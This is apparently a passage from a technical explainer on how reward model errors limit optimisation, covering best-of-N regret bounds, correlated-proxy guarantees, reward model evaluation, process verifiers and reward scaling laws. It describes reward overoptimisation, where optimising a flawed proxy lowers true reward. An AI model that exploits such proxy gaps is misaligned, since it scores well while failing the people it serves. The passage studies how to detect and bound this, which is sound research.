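| 100 | 9.5% | 0.452 |
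| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.184 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove general bounds on this effect. They define regret as how far the chosen response's true reward falls short of what a better policy would have achieved. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared distance from the true reward over the original model's responses. If the true reward is the conditional mean of the labels, ε² is the excess error. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so the mean squared distance over chosen responses is at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²). Their bound on regret includes this term, which grows with N, and another that shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. They also construct cases in which regret grows in proportion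 to √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors.

A more careful algorithm helps only up to a point. Let C be the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times more likely that policy is to write them than the original model. For any algorithm that chooses by the reward model, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, Huang and colleagues prove that there are true rewards for which regret is at least

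$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With an excess error of 0.01 and C = 100, this limit is 0.25, so a low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret. The paper's algorithm, which is designed to avoid relying on rare high scores, matches the limit up to a constant factor, and its regret stays bounded as N grows.

A bound on the largest error would be enough, because if every score is within δ of the true reward, the top-scoring response is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, however many there are. In the worst case, the chosen response is overrated by δ and the best one is underrated by δ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly derives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with the largest error rather than the average. Held-out data cannot establish δ without further assumptions, because a response too rare to appear in the sample could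 have any error.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that uses the correlation r between the reward model's score and the true reward over the original policy's responses. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's responses, minus one. For a calibrated reward model, r² is the share of the variance in true reward that it explains, which was 69% for the network in the invented case. If a calibrated reward model explains that share among responses to one prompt and its scores are Gaussian, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.48 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.32 for best-of-16. It guarantees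 no gain for best-of-64, because the penalty is then larger than the gain in score. The true reward may well keep rising past that point, but we can no longer prove it from the correlation.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with language models, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Optimising a smaller one without restriction lowered the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting tried for each penalty, the median rose from 16.37 to 16.94 under a χ² penalty and to 16.81 under the usual penalty on KL divergence (another measure of distance from the original policy). The direct check for a reward model in use is to sample the optimised policy's responses, collect two new labels for each, and compute the excess error there.

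High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result from optimisation either. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward when testing the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks those responses correctly. Even the best possible reward model, with an excess error of zero, will give nearly equal scores if almost all of the policy's responses have the same true reward.

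Errors can also build up within a single response when a predictor guides the model as it writes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies value estimates for partial responses, which developers often fit to rollouts by squared error. In one of its examples, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is acceptable. The estimated value is exact except after an a, where it is slightly too high. If it is 10% too high, choosing letters in proportion to the estimate gives an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The surplus of a's is about one standard deviation after 400 letters and almost five after 10,000, so the output hardly resembles what exact values would produce. Every string is still acceptable, but the distribution of outputs is wrong. For a broad class of errors, the paper's algorithm avoids this buildup by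 sometimes deleting what it has written and trying again.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is suitable for any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the original policy, the average gain in true reward is at most

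$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others. The best of n Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average. Real reward models can generalise to responses outside their training data, but this model represents that generalisation only crudely, through p.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with each. For the smallest model and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Over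 this range, M increases by a factor of 500, but √(log M) increases by a factor of only 1.4. In their theory, once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original policy cannot raise this limit on the true reward, even if the reward model's scores keep rising.
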